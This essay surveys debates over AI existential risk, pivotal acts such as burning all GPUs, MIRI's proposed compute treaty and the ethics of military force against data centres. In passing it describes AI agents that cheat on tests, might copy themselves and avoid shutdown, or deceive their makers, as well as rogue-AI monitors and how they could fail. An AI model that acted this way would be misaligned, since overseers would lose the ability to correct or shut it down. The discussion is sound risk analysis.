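In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in related fields, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that might change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Between the start and end of the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their views.

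Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

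The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. One reader of the results argued that such arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's failure to persuade forecasters with good records is a strong sign that their argument is wrong too. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because there is no past example to point to.

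The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is close to what they had in mind, although the agents didn't show that they could survive a shutdown.

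### Who has been right so far

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to use the International Mathematical Olympiad as a test. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability, so someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour him by about two to one, which is a modest change.

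The result is also better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether it improves in jumps. A Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold in 2024, so the last step to gold wasn't large. Christiano believes in gradual progress, but in September 2026 he still saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

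Sceptics of language models have a poor record. Alexander has collected doubts that Pinker expressed from 2019 onwards, when GPT-2 was new. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that such models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models wouldn't make such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they still would, and GPT-4 was able to do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

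Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, but they show a clear pattern. Pinker's mistakes are a reason to distrust his judgment of what AI will soon be able to do. They are less of a reason to dismiss his doubts that a capable AI would want to take over, since nothing has yet tested those doubts.

Specialists and superforecasters also underestimated AI. In 2023, the researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's models seem to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three years. In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

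Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He also expected AI to come from hand-written programs rather than neural networks. His critics add that he didn't foresee how easily developers could make capable language models behave in a friendly way. He was right that AI would become enormously important, at a time when few people believed it. But his errors about how AI would develop matter more for his argument, because foom was originally a claim about what a self-rewriting program would do.

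### Can anyone test the argument before the end?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think these mistakes should count against Yudkowsky more than they have. They write that he and Soares say their theory allowed for whatever happens. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, no observation can count against it until they exist, which would be too late.

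Barnett and colleagues cite AI's friendly behaviour as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. They also say that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as cheating on tests and antisemitic outbursts, looks human rather than alien.

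All three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, so a worldwide halt to AI development would ruin their business. Mechanize also sponsored Hanania's post about how little the experts agree. These interests are a reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't make the objection any weaker.

A commenter on the essay replied that the relevant behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that logical arguments still count. Some true claims about one-off events can't be tested in advance, so their credibility depends on whether the theory behind them has passed tests elsewhere. If astronomers calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2060, people should believe them because the same laws of motion have correctly predicted thousands of other orbits.

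Parts of Yudkowsky's theory can be tested like this. A second METR study at Anthropic could show whether self-improvement is accelerating. The claim that an ordinary goal can lead an AI to do forbidden things also applies to weaker systems. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay, is an example. But Barnett and colleagues also expect AIs to cheat on tests, so the attack fits both theories.

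There is no such test for the claim that safeguards which worked on every weaker system will fail on the first one able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on that claim. His critics expect developers to keep finding and fixing problems as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but this is also untested, because none of those models could have overpowered the people fixing it.

### What the numbers are worth

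The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. They argued that only judgement is available here, because AI has never driven a species like ours extinct and no theory predicts whether it will in the way that physical laws predict the paths of asteroids. A good record on other questions doesn't show that this judgement is reliable. Someone who predicts elections well might be wrong by a factor of a hundred about very rare events without anyone finding out.

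*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests giving a range for the probability of AI doom instead of a single number. Imagine a die with a star on one side, nothing on two sides, and three sides that you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and you don't know enough to pick a single number in between. For AI, most of the sides are unseen, so the range would be even wider.

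A government still has to decide, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. It doesn't need an exact figure when the same choice is right across the whole plausible range. If the sceptics' 0.12% were the chance of everyone dying, the expected toll would be about ten million deaths, which is enough to justify safety tests and emergency plans. A reader of Hanania's post makes much the same point about 2% and 17%. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is far stronger against measures that would themselves do great harm, because whether those measures are worthwhile depends on a probability that nobody can check.

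Expert opinion can't supply that number. Researchers who train models know little about pandemics or armies, and the superforecasters who know how often events surprise people have underestimated AI. Averaging thousands of answers removes random errors but not shared ones, and the mathematics forecasts suggest that AI researchers shared a large error about the speed of progress.

Their opinions are better evidence against confidence in either direction. People who had studied the question and understood each other's arguments still ended up at 0.12% and 20%, so expert opinion can't justify an estimate of 99% or zero. Most of the institute's questions will be settled in 2030. The results may show which group predicts AI better over a few years, but the sceptics could be right on all of them and still be wrong about 2100.

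## Pivotal acts: the case for them and the practical objections

Yudkowsky and his colleagues define a pivotal act narrowly because they worry that researchers could otherwise call almost any useful work pivotal. For example, a paper on self-driving cars and unemployment might make countries slightly friendlier to one another, and so make an AI arms race slightly less likely. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 51% would be very good but not pivotal, because people would still face the same danger afterwards.

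A pivotal act doesn't have to destroy anything. In one proposed example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each calendar month would give the researchers more than 800 years to work on alignment, though this wouldn't make anyone safe by itself.

### Burning all the GPUs

The best-known example is much more aggressive. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that uses tiny machines to burn all GPUs, the processors developers use to train and run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, because the machines would have to hunt for GPUs all over the world, which he thinks would make the task needlessly hard to do safely. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He also thinks every real candidate is too extreme for people to discuss respectably, so he picked one he could disown, which leaves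 his critics without a real proposal to examine.

*We should think about the pivotal act again* asks what would stop people from building new GPUs. Very little would if the factories survived. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. Factories could replace all of it in about a year at their present rate.

Yudkowsky has also described a fuller version, in which the machines would prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would solve the problem of replacement, but it would turn a single act into lasting control over the world's computers, and someone would have to decide when to end it. A reader asked him why the nearest government wouldn't arrest the team and take its AI. Yudkowsky answered that the example was unrealistic, but a real project would have the same problem.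 Unless a government backed it, its AI would have to be able to hold off armies, and the project would become something like a world government.

### Why one safe AI isn't enough

Suppose a careful project builds a powerful AI that does what its makers want. Other projects are still working on theirs, and Yudkowsky expected five of them to reach a world-ending level within two years. Even if each had only a 20% chance of losing control, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would. He thinks the chance for each project is far higher than 20%.

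The careful project can't solve this by building something weak and harmless. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from destroying the world. An agreement among the largest companies to wait doesn't help much either, because chips and algorithms keep improving until smaller projects can destroy the world too. He concludes that the leader must use its AI to stop the others while few or none of them have caught up.

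For a pivotal act to work, the leader has to be far ahead in ability while its rivals are close behind in time. Foom would make both true, because a lead of a few months would become an enormous lead in ability. If progress were gradual, a leader with the same head start probably couldn't disable computers that rivals were defending with their own AIs. It would then have no decisive strategic advantage, and trying to stop everyone else might just start a fight.

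Slow, widely shared progress would also make careless projects less dangerous in some ways. If an AI can destroy humanity only by overpowering everyone else, a project two years behind would have to defeat AIs two years ahead. But some dangers may depend only on an AI reaching a fixed level of ability. If an AI at that level can design a disease that nobody can stop, better AIs elsewhere may not save anyone. Someone would then still have to stop careless projects, however slowly AI had improved. Slow progress would give governments time to do this, so one laboratory wouldn't have to.

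### What the intention does to a laboratory

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote two posts in 2022 against planning to act alone. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first laboratory with safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. He defined force as violating, or threatening to violate, other people's property rights or the norms of public communication, even if nobody got hurt. The laboratory might break into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or have its AI flood the media with campaigns to get those competitors closed.

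Critch mainly argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to work with other institutions, and as the team grew they would start to distrust one another too. New staff would question the plan, and their colleagues would wonder whether they might betray it. If the team got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop it.

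The plan would also frighten competitors. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies would find out that the laboratory was willing to attack them, which would give them a reason to reach AGI first and take more risks on the way. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the plan requires people willing to ignore national borders as well as property law. A chief executive who hired such people would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

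A critic of Critch's first post replied that companies already have so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter. That is plausible for companies, which compete for money and staff, but less convincing for governments. If a laboratory planned to disable the country's computers, the army would have a very strong reason to seize it.

### The step Critch rejects

Critch accepts most of the argument for a pivotal act. He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group builds a safe AGI and the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one, though he would say that "the world", rather than the group, allows them to continue. But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He thinks the argument falsely assumes that the group has to do everything itself.

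Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems. It could show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and the outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch would accept destroying hardware in some cases, and he thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he doesn't think AI companies should plan to build them, partly because an AGI that carried out an attack on hardware might be deceiving its makers.

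John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that people had already seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and governments still hadn't banned it. He thought this was the easier case, because everyone knows what a plague is and no huge industry depends on the research. He also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought acting alone was many times more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before proposing anything harder.

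About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction, because governments had moved slightly closer to restricting AI research. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was a more dramatic demonstration than any company would have arranged, and politicians responded, though they have not yet passed a binding law. So far Critch seems right that evidence can influence outsiders, but nobody has shown that it can influence them enough in time.

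Wentworth's request for a comparison is fair, but the comparison should include both a project's chance of completing the act and the risk that a laboratory starts a war by trying, or takes control and then misuses it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Another commenter suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who found themselves able to carry one out should do so. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to think these people would be biased when weighing the risks.

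Even unbiased actors can go ahead when they shouldn't. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air, and each decides by itself. Only one needs to go ahead, so the most optimistic country in effect decides for all of them. The more countries there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to have made a mistake.

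Suppose that ten actors can each carry out a pivotal act that would be a disaster, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone could act, the chance of the disaster would fall to about one in 7,000.

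This assumes the actors make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote wouldn't help. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so the real figure is probably between these extremes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks. An actor that is alone in wanting to go ahead should treat the disagreement as evidence that it has made a mistake. But too much caution can also do harm. If the act would save everyone, and each of the ten had a 90% chance of recognizing this, they would all agree only 35% of the time, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would usually block it.

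The same arithmetic also supports Yudkowsky. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging their own AI to be safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them runs a dangerous AI. The curse is therefore a reason both to want someone to stop careless projects and to distrust any single project that offers to do it. Both reasons favour having several parties decide together.

### Critch's pivotal process

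Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course and that no weak AI could safely bring this about by itself. He takes the second point as a reason not to leave the whole change to one actor. In a pivotal process, many people and institutions each contribute part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various governments installed them in their own territory. He thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change everything at once, and easier because it wouldn't alarm everyone, though he doesn't promise that humanity will manage it.

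Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software. He also asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and how people could be sure that whoever ran the emitters would stay friendly. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such plans are frightening.

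A detector that reacts to anything suspicious would keep shutting down harmless computers, while one that reacts only to strong evidence might miss a rogue AI. Engineers would have to keep updating the detector as AI changed, and every update would give an attacker another chance to compromise it. A commenter who had worked on such systems thought good design could make the monitors much harder to hack than people assume. For example, the machines that read internet traffic could send only simple, fixed messages to a central computer, and people could check each alarm before anyone acted on it. But he warned that the system might fail even if nobody hacked it, because nobody knows what signs of a rogue AI to look for.

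Yudkowsky has shown that this outcome would be drastic however people reached it, but not that the way they reach it makes no difference. If governments install emitters under their own laws, they can argue about the rules, and voters or courts can object. A laboratory that acts in secret gets no such correction. Critch had also asked his readers to set aside whether the example would be enough to make the world safe.

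A defender of pivotal acts raised a different worry, that extra institutions could slow a careful project until a careless one overtook it. He compared this to the FDA's restrictions on COVID tests early in the pandemic. The restrictions reduced the harm from bad tests, but in his view the lack of testing did far more harm. The comparison is a good one if the careful project has only months, but if it has years, the delay matters less than the chance to find mistakes.

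Some researchers dislike the idea of looking for a decisive event. One of them compared AI to a nuclear power station, where most of the safety comes from many layers of protection rather than a single intervention. Defenders of pivotal acts answer that AGI would be new, so we can learn little about it from how people made older technologies safe. They also think that people who propose many small improvements often fail to explain when the danger would end.

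### If foom is real

Critics of pivotal acts usually assume that progress will be gradual and that many projects will share in it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepts their complaint that the plan is hostile to other people. But she asks what a project should do if the critics are wrong about the takeoff and it will leave everyone else behind, can align its AI, and can't persuade governments to join it.

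Kosoy proposes that the project promise never to make anyone regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. On Earth it would obey international law, with narrow exceptions. The main one would let it break the law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, for example if another laboratory was about to build a deadly AI. It would compensate economies it disrupted and use superhuman persuasion only to argue honestly for true conclusions. It would also build colonies in space and invite most people on Earth to move there.

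A reader asked how the project could know it was in such a world, and recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had once used game theory to argue for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Kosoy answered that the project would only need to be sure that its AI was aligned, since the AI would still keep its promises if a slower takeoff left it with less power.

This is a good answer for her plan, which is meant to do little damage if its assumptions are wrong, but it doesn't work for more destructive plans. The reader was most worried about people who would slightly improve the odds of surviving foom while doing enormous harm in every other case. If the chance of foom is 10%, a plan that helps only in that case has a 90% chance of doing damage without any benefit.

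Kosoy's plan would also require the AI to understand law, honesty and other people's interests well enough to keep the promises. An AI that only disables chips might not need that understanding. And the project's rivals would have to believe the promises before anyone could test them.

### An AI strong enough to do it

Yudkowsky himself gives a strong technical reason to doubt that anyone could carry out a pivotal act safely. He argues that if a weak, harmless AI could do it, people could probably do it already without one. Any AI that can do what people can't, against opponents trying to stop it, must therefore be powerful enough to be dangerous. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its safeguards keep working.

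Developers also couldn't train an AI to carry out a pivotal act by letting it practise. An AI can play millions of games of Go, but it can't make a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs, because people would notice. It would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones it had never encountered.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to reduce the danger by choosing the pivotal act that needs the least dangerous thinking. For example, an AI could be superhuman at designing small machines without being able to reason well about people. Its makers could let it search for solutions within one subject and make it ask permission before combining ideas from several. It would then have fewer ways to plan against them than a general superintelligence would.

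Limiting an AI to one task is difficult because skills learned for one task carry over to others. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that can find every GPU in the world has to cope with locked buildings and frightened owners, so it would probably learn a lot about people too. Kosoy suspects that a general AI with good goals would be easier to align than a powerful AI that its makers keep within narrow limits. No one has built either kind of AI, so the disagreement remains theoretical.

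The doubts about godlike AI also apply to pivotal acts. If diamond nanomachines can't work without years of experiments, a well-meaning laboratory couldn't use them to burn GPUs, just as a hostile AI couldn't use them to kill people. Attacking rivals' software would be more realistic, but rivals can restore it from backups.

### What Yudkowsky and MIRI recommend now

A pivotal act requires an AI that its makers can trust, and MIRI no longer expects anyone to have one in time. MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent extinction. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky calls for keeping the expensive chips behind large AIs in a limited number of data centres and using them only under international supervision. He doesn't deny that such a law relies on force, but he argues that people can predict and avoid lawful force, and he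 distinguishes it sharply from violence by individuals.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft agreement that its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, which is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need monitoring and approval.

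Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the banned level, so a small group would find it hard to cheat with a cluster just under the limit. Because better algorithms could still let such a group do more with the same number of calculations, the agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

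Yudkowsky had mentioned this possibility in *AGI Ruin*, but only as an exception, writing that a pause by the leading projects would merely delay disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. MIRI now proposes to stop both, at least where they lead towards superintelligence.

The proposal is structured more like Critch's pivotal process than a pivotal act. Many institutions would carry it out, and the United States and China would have to agree on major decisions. A country could leave with a year's notice. The proposal would be much stricter than the regulation Critch had in mind, and states could use military force as a last resort. But it deals with the unilateralist's curse better than a secret plan would, because no laboratory could decide by itself when to act.

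MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once. It suggests the United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each side can check. It thinks a near miss or a surge of public concern could make politicians willing to go further.

Yudkowsky once doubted that governments would act together even against gain-of-function research, but his plan now depends on them acting together against AI, a far more profitable technology. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he told the New York Times that he would call his book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

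## The ethics of accepting mass death to prevent extinction

A treaty against superintelligence needs some way to deal with countries that refuse to join. Yudkowsky proposed a way in TIME magazine in March 2023, and critics have quoted the article ever since as evidence that he would sacrifice billions of people to stop AI. Some of them misread it, but other remarks of his are harder to defend. Even without the misreadings, the question remains of how much killing anyone could justify to prevent human extinction.

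### What Yudkowsky wrote

The TIME article replied to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AIs. Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wanted governments to track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, and that diplomats should treat extinction by AI as a worse danger than full nuclear war.

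VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons. He denied this on Twitter, saying that the strikes would be conventional and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. He still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to announce the threat of strikes because, in his view, both world wars started when countries were unclear about what they would fight over.

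The wording of the article supports Yudkowsky. But VICE is more convincing about the consequences when it argues that a war would certainly follow if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other's territory. In Yudkowsky's own example, the United States, Britain and China are on the same side, and Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, is building the cluster. He is therefore asking people to accept a substantial risk.

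A few days after the article appeared, someone asked Yudkowsky on Twitter how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive, living close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population" with a reliable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the tweet, worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. The philosopher Émile Torres calculates in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* that the tweet would allow more than eight billion deaths, since estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people.

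Yudkowsky has therefore proposed a conventional attack that might lead another country to start a nuclear war, but he has never proposed starting one. People can judge that policy by how likely the war is and how much danger the attack would remove. The tweet is different because, on the kindest reading, it only ranks a world with 40,000 survivors above a world with none. Hardly anyone would disagree with that ranking, but it doesn't entitle anyone to bring about the first world to avoid a risk of the second. A doctor can think five deaths worse than one without being entitled to kill one patient to save five. But Yudkowsky was answering a question about how many people were *allowed* to die, so readers who took the tweet as permission weren't being unfair.

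Yudkowsky wrote that threatening force and never needing to use it is not very different, morally, from using it. He did not defend the TIME proposal by saying that a believable threat would seldom have to be carried out. He thinks people who call for laws and treaties should admit that these can end in war or in sanctions that starve families.

### Counting the lives

Suppose an act would certainly kill 1 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people but would remove a risk of extinction. If only people alive today count, expected deaths are the same with or without the act when that risk is about 12%, because 12% of 8.2 billion is roughly 1 billion. If a lottery chose the victims, a purely selfish person would also be indifferent at that level of risk, since their chance of dying would be about 12% either way.

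If there is only a 10% chance that the danger is real, and the act has a 50% chance of working, it cuts the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. That would save 410 million people on average but kill a billion.

Counting future people changes the answer. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the Earth supported a billion people for a billion years, there would be 10^16 more lives of a hundred years each. If each of those counts as much as a life today, cutting extinction risk by one in ten million would offset a billion deaths. A cut of 5 percentage points is half a million times as large.

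But the act could cause the extinction it was meant to prevent, for example through a nuclear war and the resulting famine. The table includes this possibility for an act that kills a billion people and has a 50% chance of removing the danger posed by AI.

| Extinction risk without the act | Chance that the act causes extinction | Change in extinction risk | Worth it, counting only the living? | Worth it, counting 10^16 future lives? |
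|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | Falls by 49.5 points | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | None | Falls by 5 points | No | Yes |
| 10% | 6% | Rises by 0.7 points | No | No |
| 0.12% | 0.1% | Rises by 0.04 points | No | No |

In the last two rows, the act makes extinction more likely, so the larger the future at stake, the worse the act is. Someone who cares enormously about future generations and accepts the sceptics' 0.12% chance that AI ends humanity should fear the act more than AI.

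It is also unclear what would count as success. After a war that killed a billion people, the survivors would still know how to build AI, and might do so a few decades later under less stable governments. The war would have saved humanity only if the survivors used those decades to make AI safe or kept the ban in place.

Yudkowsky's airstrike differs from the act in the table because it might kill very few people. If it had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed five billion, the expected toll would be 250 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the strike would be justified if the data centre added more than about 3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so on his view the strike easily passes this test. Someone who thought this one data centre added 1 point would conclude that the strike was not justified.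 Repeated strikes also raise the risk of war, and five would have a 23% chance of starting at least one.

### If AI really would kill everyone

Many people reject this sort of arithmetic whatever the numbers. Most of us think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to give the organs to five dying patients. One explanation is that the surgeon would be using the visitor as a means, since the plan works only if the visitor dies. The doctrine of double effect is more lenient about harm that is a side effect. It may allow a pilot to bomb a weapons factory knowing that some people nearby will die, provided that the good at stake is large enough and no less harmful method would work.

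An airstrike on a data centre is much more like bombing the factory. Nobody's death helps the plan, and if a nuclear war followed, another government would have chosen to start it. Sanctions are harder to defend on this ground, though they sound milder. If they work by making a population suffer until its government gives in, then the families who starve are being used. The right not to be used in this way counts against part of what Yudkowsky accepts, but it doesn't rule out the airstrike. To rule that out, a critic has to argue that the risk of war is out of proportion to the danger, which again means comparing the numbers.

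Another common belief is that killing is worse than letting die. Suppose it is five times as bad. If only living people count, an act that kills a billion people must then remove a 61% risk of extinction, rather than 12%, to be justified. If killing is ten times as bad, even preventing certain extinction wouldn't justify the act, because there aren't ten billion people to save. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who leaves out future people, but it makes almost no difference for anyone who includes 10^16 of them, because a factor of ten only raises the required reduction in risk from one in ten million to one in a million.

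If extinction is nearly certain, Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that the victims would have died anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, although he objected to utilitarianism for making the choice look obvious. The man Jim shoots loses only a few minutes of life. If AI were sure to kill everyone within five years, people who died in stopping it would lose at most five years each, and everyone else could live out their lives. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the comparison fails, because the victims would probably have survived anyway.

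Williams's captives also beg Jim to accept, whereas nobody has asked the people who would die in a war over a data centre for their consent. Yudkowsky can answer that the builders of a dangerous AI haven't asked for anyone's consent either, and that people may defend themselves without the attacker's permission. That justifies force against the builders, and perhaps some harm to people living near the site. The argument is much harder to extend to the deaths of a billion people in countries that had no part in the dispute.

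Yudkowsky relies on his distinction between lawful force and private violence rather than on consent, though he doesn't claim that lawful force is always right. He also concedes that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so attacking a country that hasn't signed would be extraordinary.

Yudkowsky hasn't always insisted on lawful force. Truthdig quotes his answer to a question about whether he would have supported bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019. He said that he probably would bomb it if he could do so secretly, and then "throw up a lot", though he put the chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people at only about 50%. The question involved time travel, so he wasn't proposing a plan, but a secret bombing would plainly be unlawful.

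### Rules for emergencies

Few philosophers think rights hold whatever the consequences. According to threshold deontology, killing one innocent person to save a hundred is wrong, but it becomes permissible if it would save enough people. Critics ask where the threshold is, and why one more life should turn a murder into a duty. That problem doesn't arise if extinction is certain, because extinction would exceed any threshold that could be reached.

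Doubt about whether AI would cause extinction brings the difficulty back in another form. Passing the threshold lifts the special ban on killing, but the act still has to save more people than it kills. An act that kills a billion people to save an expected 410 million fails that test, so a threshold deontologist could approve of it only by giving great weight to people who haven't been born.

The best-known rule of this kind for war comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill and argued that a government may deliberately attack civilians only when a danger is imminent and of the most extreme kind, and nothing else would work. Walzer thought Britain was in this position when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could hit back only by bombing cities. He thought the emergency ended once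 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and he condemned the bombing that continued until 1945. He also held that leaders who override people's rights in an emergency are still guilty of doing so.

Extinction is extreme enough for Walzer, but his requirement of imminence is harder to meet. The German army had visibly reached the Channel in 1940, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so governments would have to act on an argument. Yudkowsky would say that waiting until they can see it would be fatal. He may be right, in which case Walzer's rule doesn't suit this danger. But without the requirement of imminence, any government with a frightening theory could declare an emergency. Emergency measures can also outlast their justification, as in Walzer's own example, where the British kept bombing cities for about three years after he thought it had stopped being justified.

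Walzer's rule concerns deliberate attacks on civilians, and the strike in the TIME article is not one. The rule would matter more for threats to kill civilians. Nuclear-armed states already threaten to kill millions of them if attacked, and Walzer reluctantly accepted this because he thought the supreme emergency had become permanent. Yudkowsky's proposal is therefore closer to existing policy than it sounds, though someone could reasonably conclude that existing policy is wrong too.

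### If the danger is in doubt

Other objections rest on the possibility that Yudkowsky is wrong about AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted catastrophe from population growth. Ehrlich expected the end within about 15 years, and he supported a plan to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. India's population has nearly tripled since then, and it is now the world's largest exporter of rice. If governments had followed the plan, many people could have starved because of a confident forecast that was wrong.

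One failed prophet doesn't show that the next is wrong, and Yudkowsky's defenders could name warnings that people should have heeded. Any list of past extinction forecasts will also contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Ehrlich's example is more useful as a lesson about remedies. If he had asked only for contraception and better seeds, his mistake would have done very little harm.

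Lawfare lists the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting someone to build superintelligence: companies are trying to, AI could automate the research, and no law of physics forbids it. Those are decent reasons to think it will exist one day, but they don't show how many people it would kill. Near-certainty that it would kill everyone would have to rest on arguments about goals and safeguards that are still largely untested.

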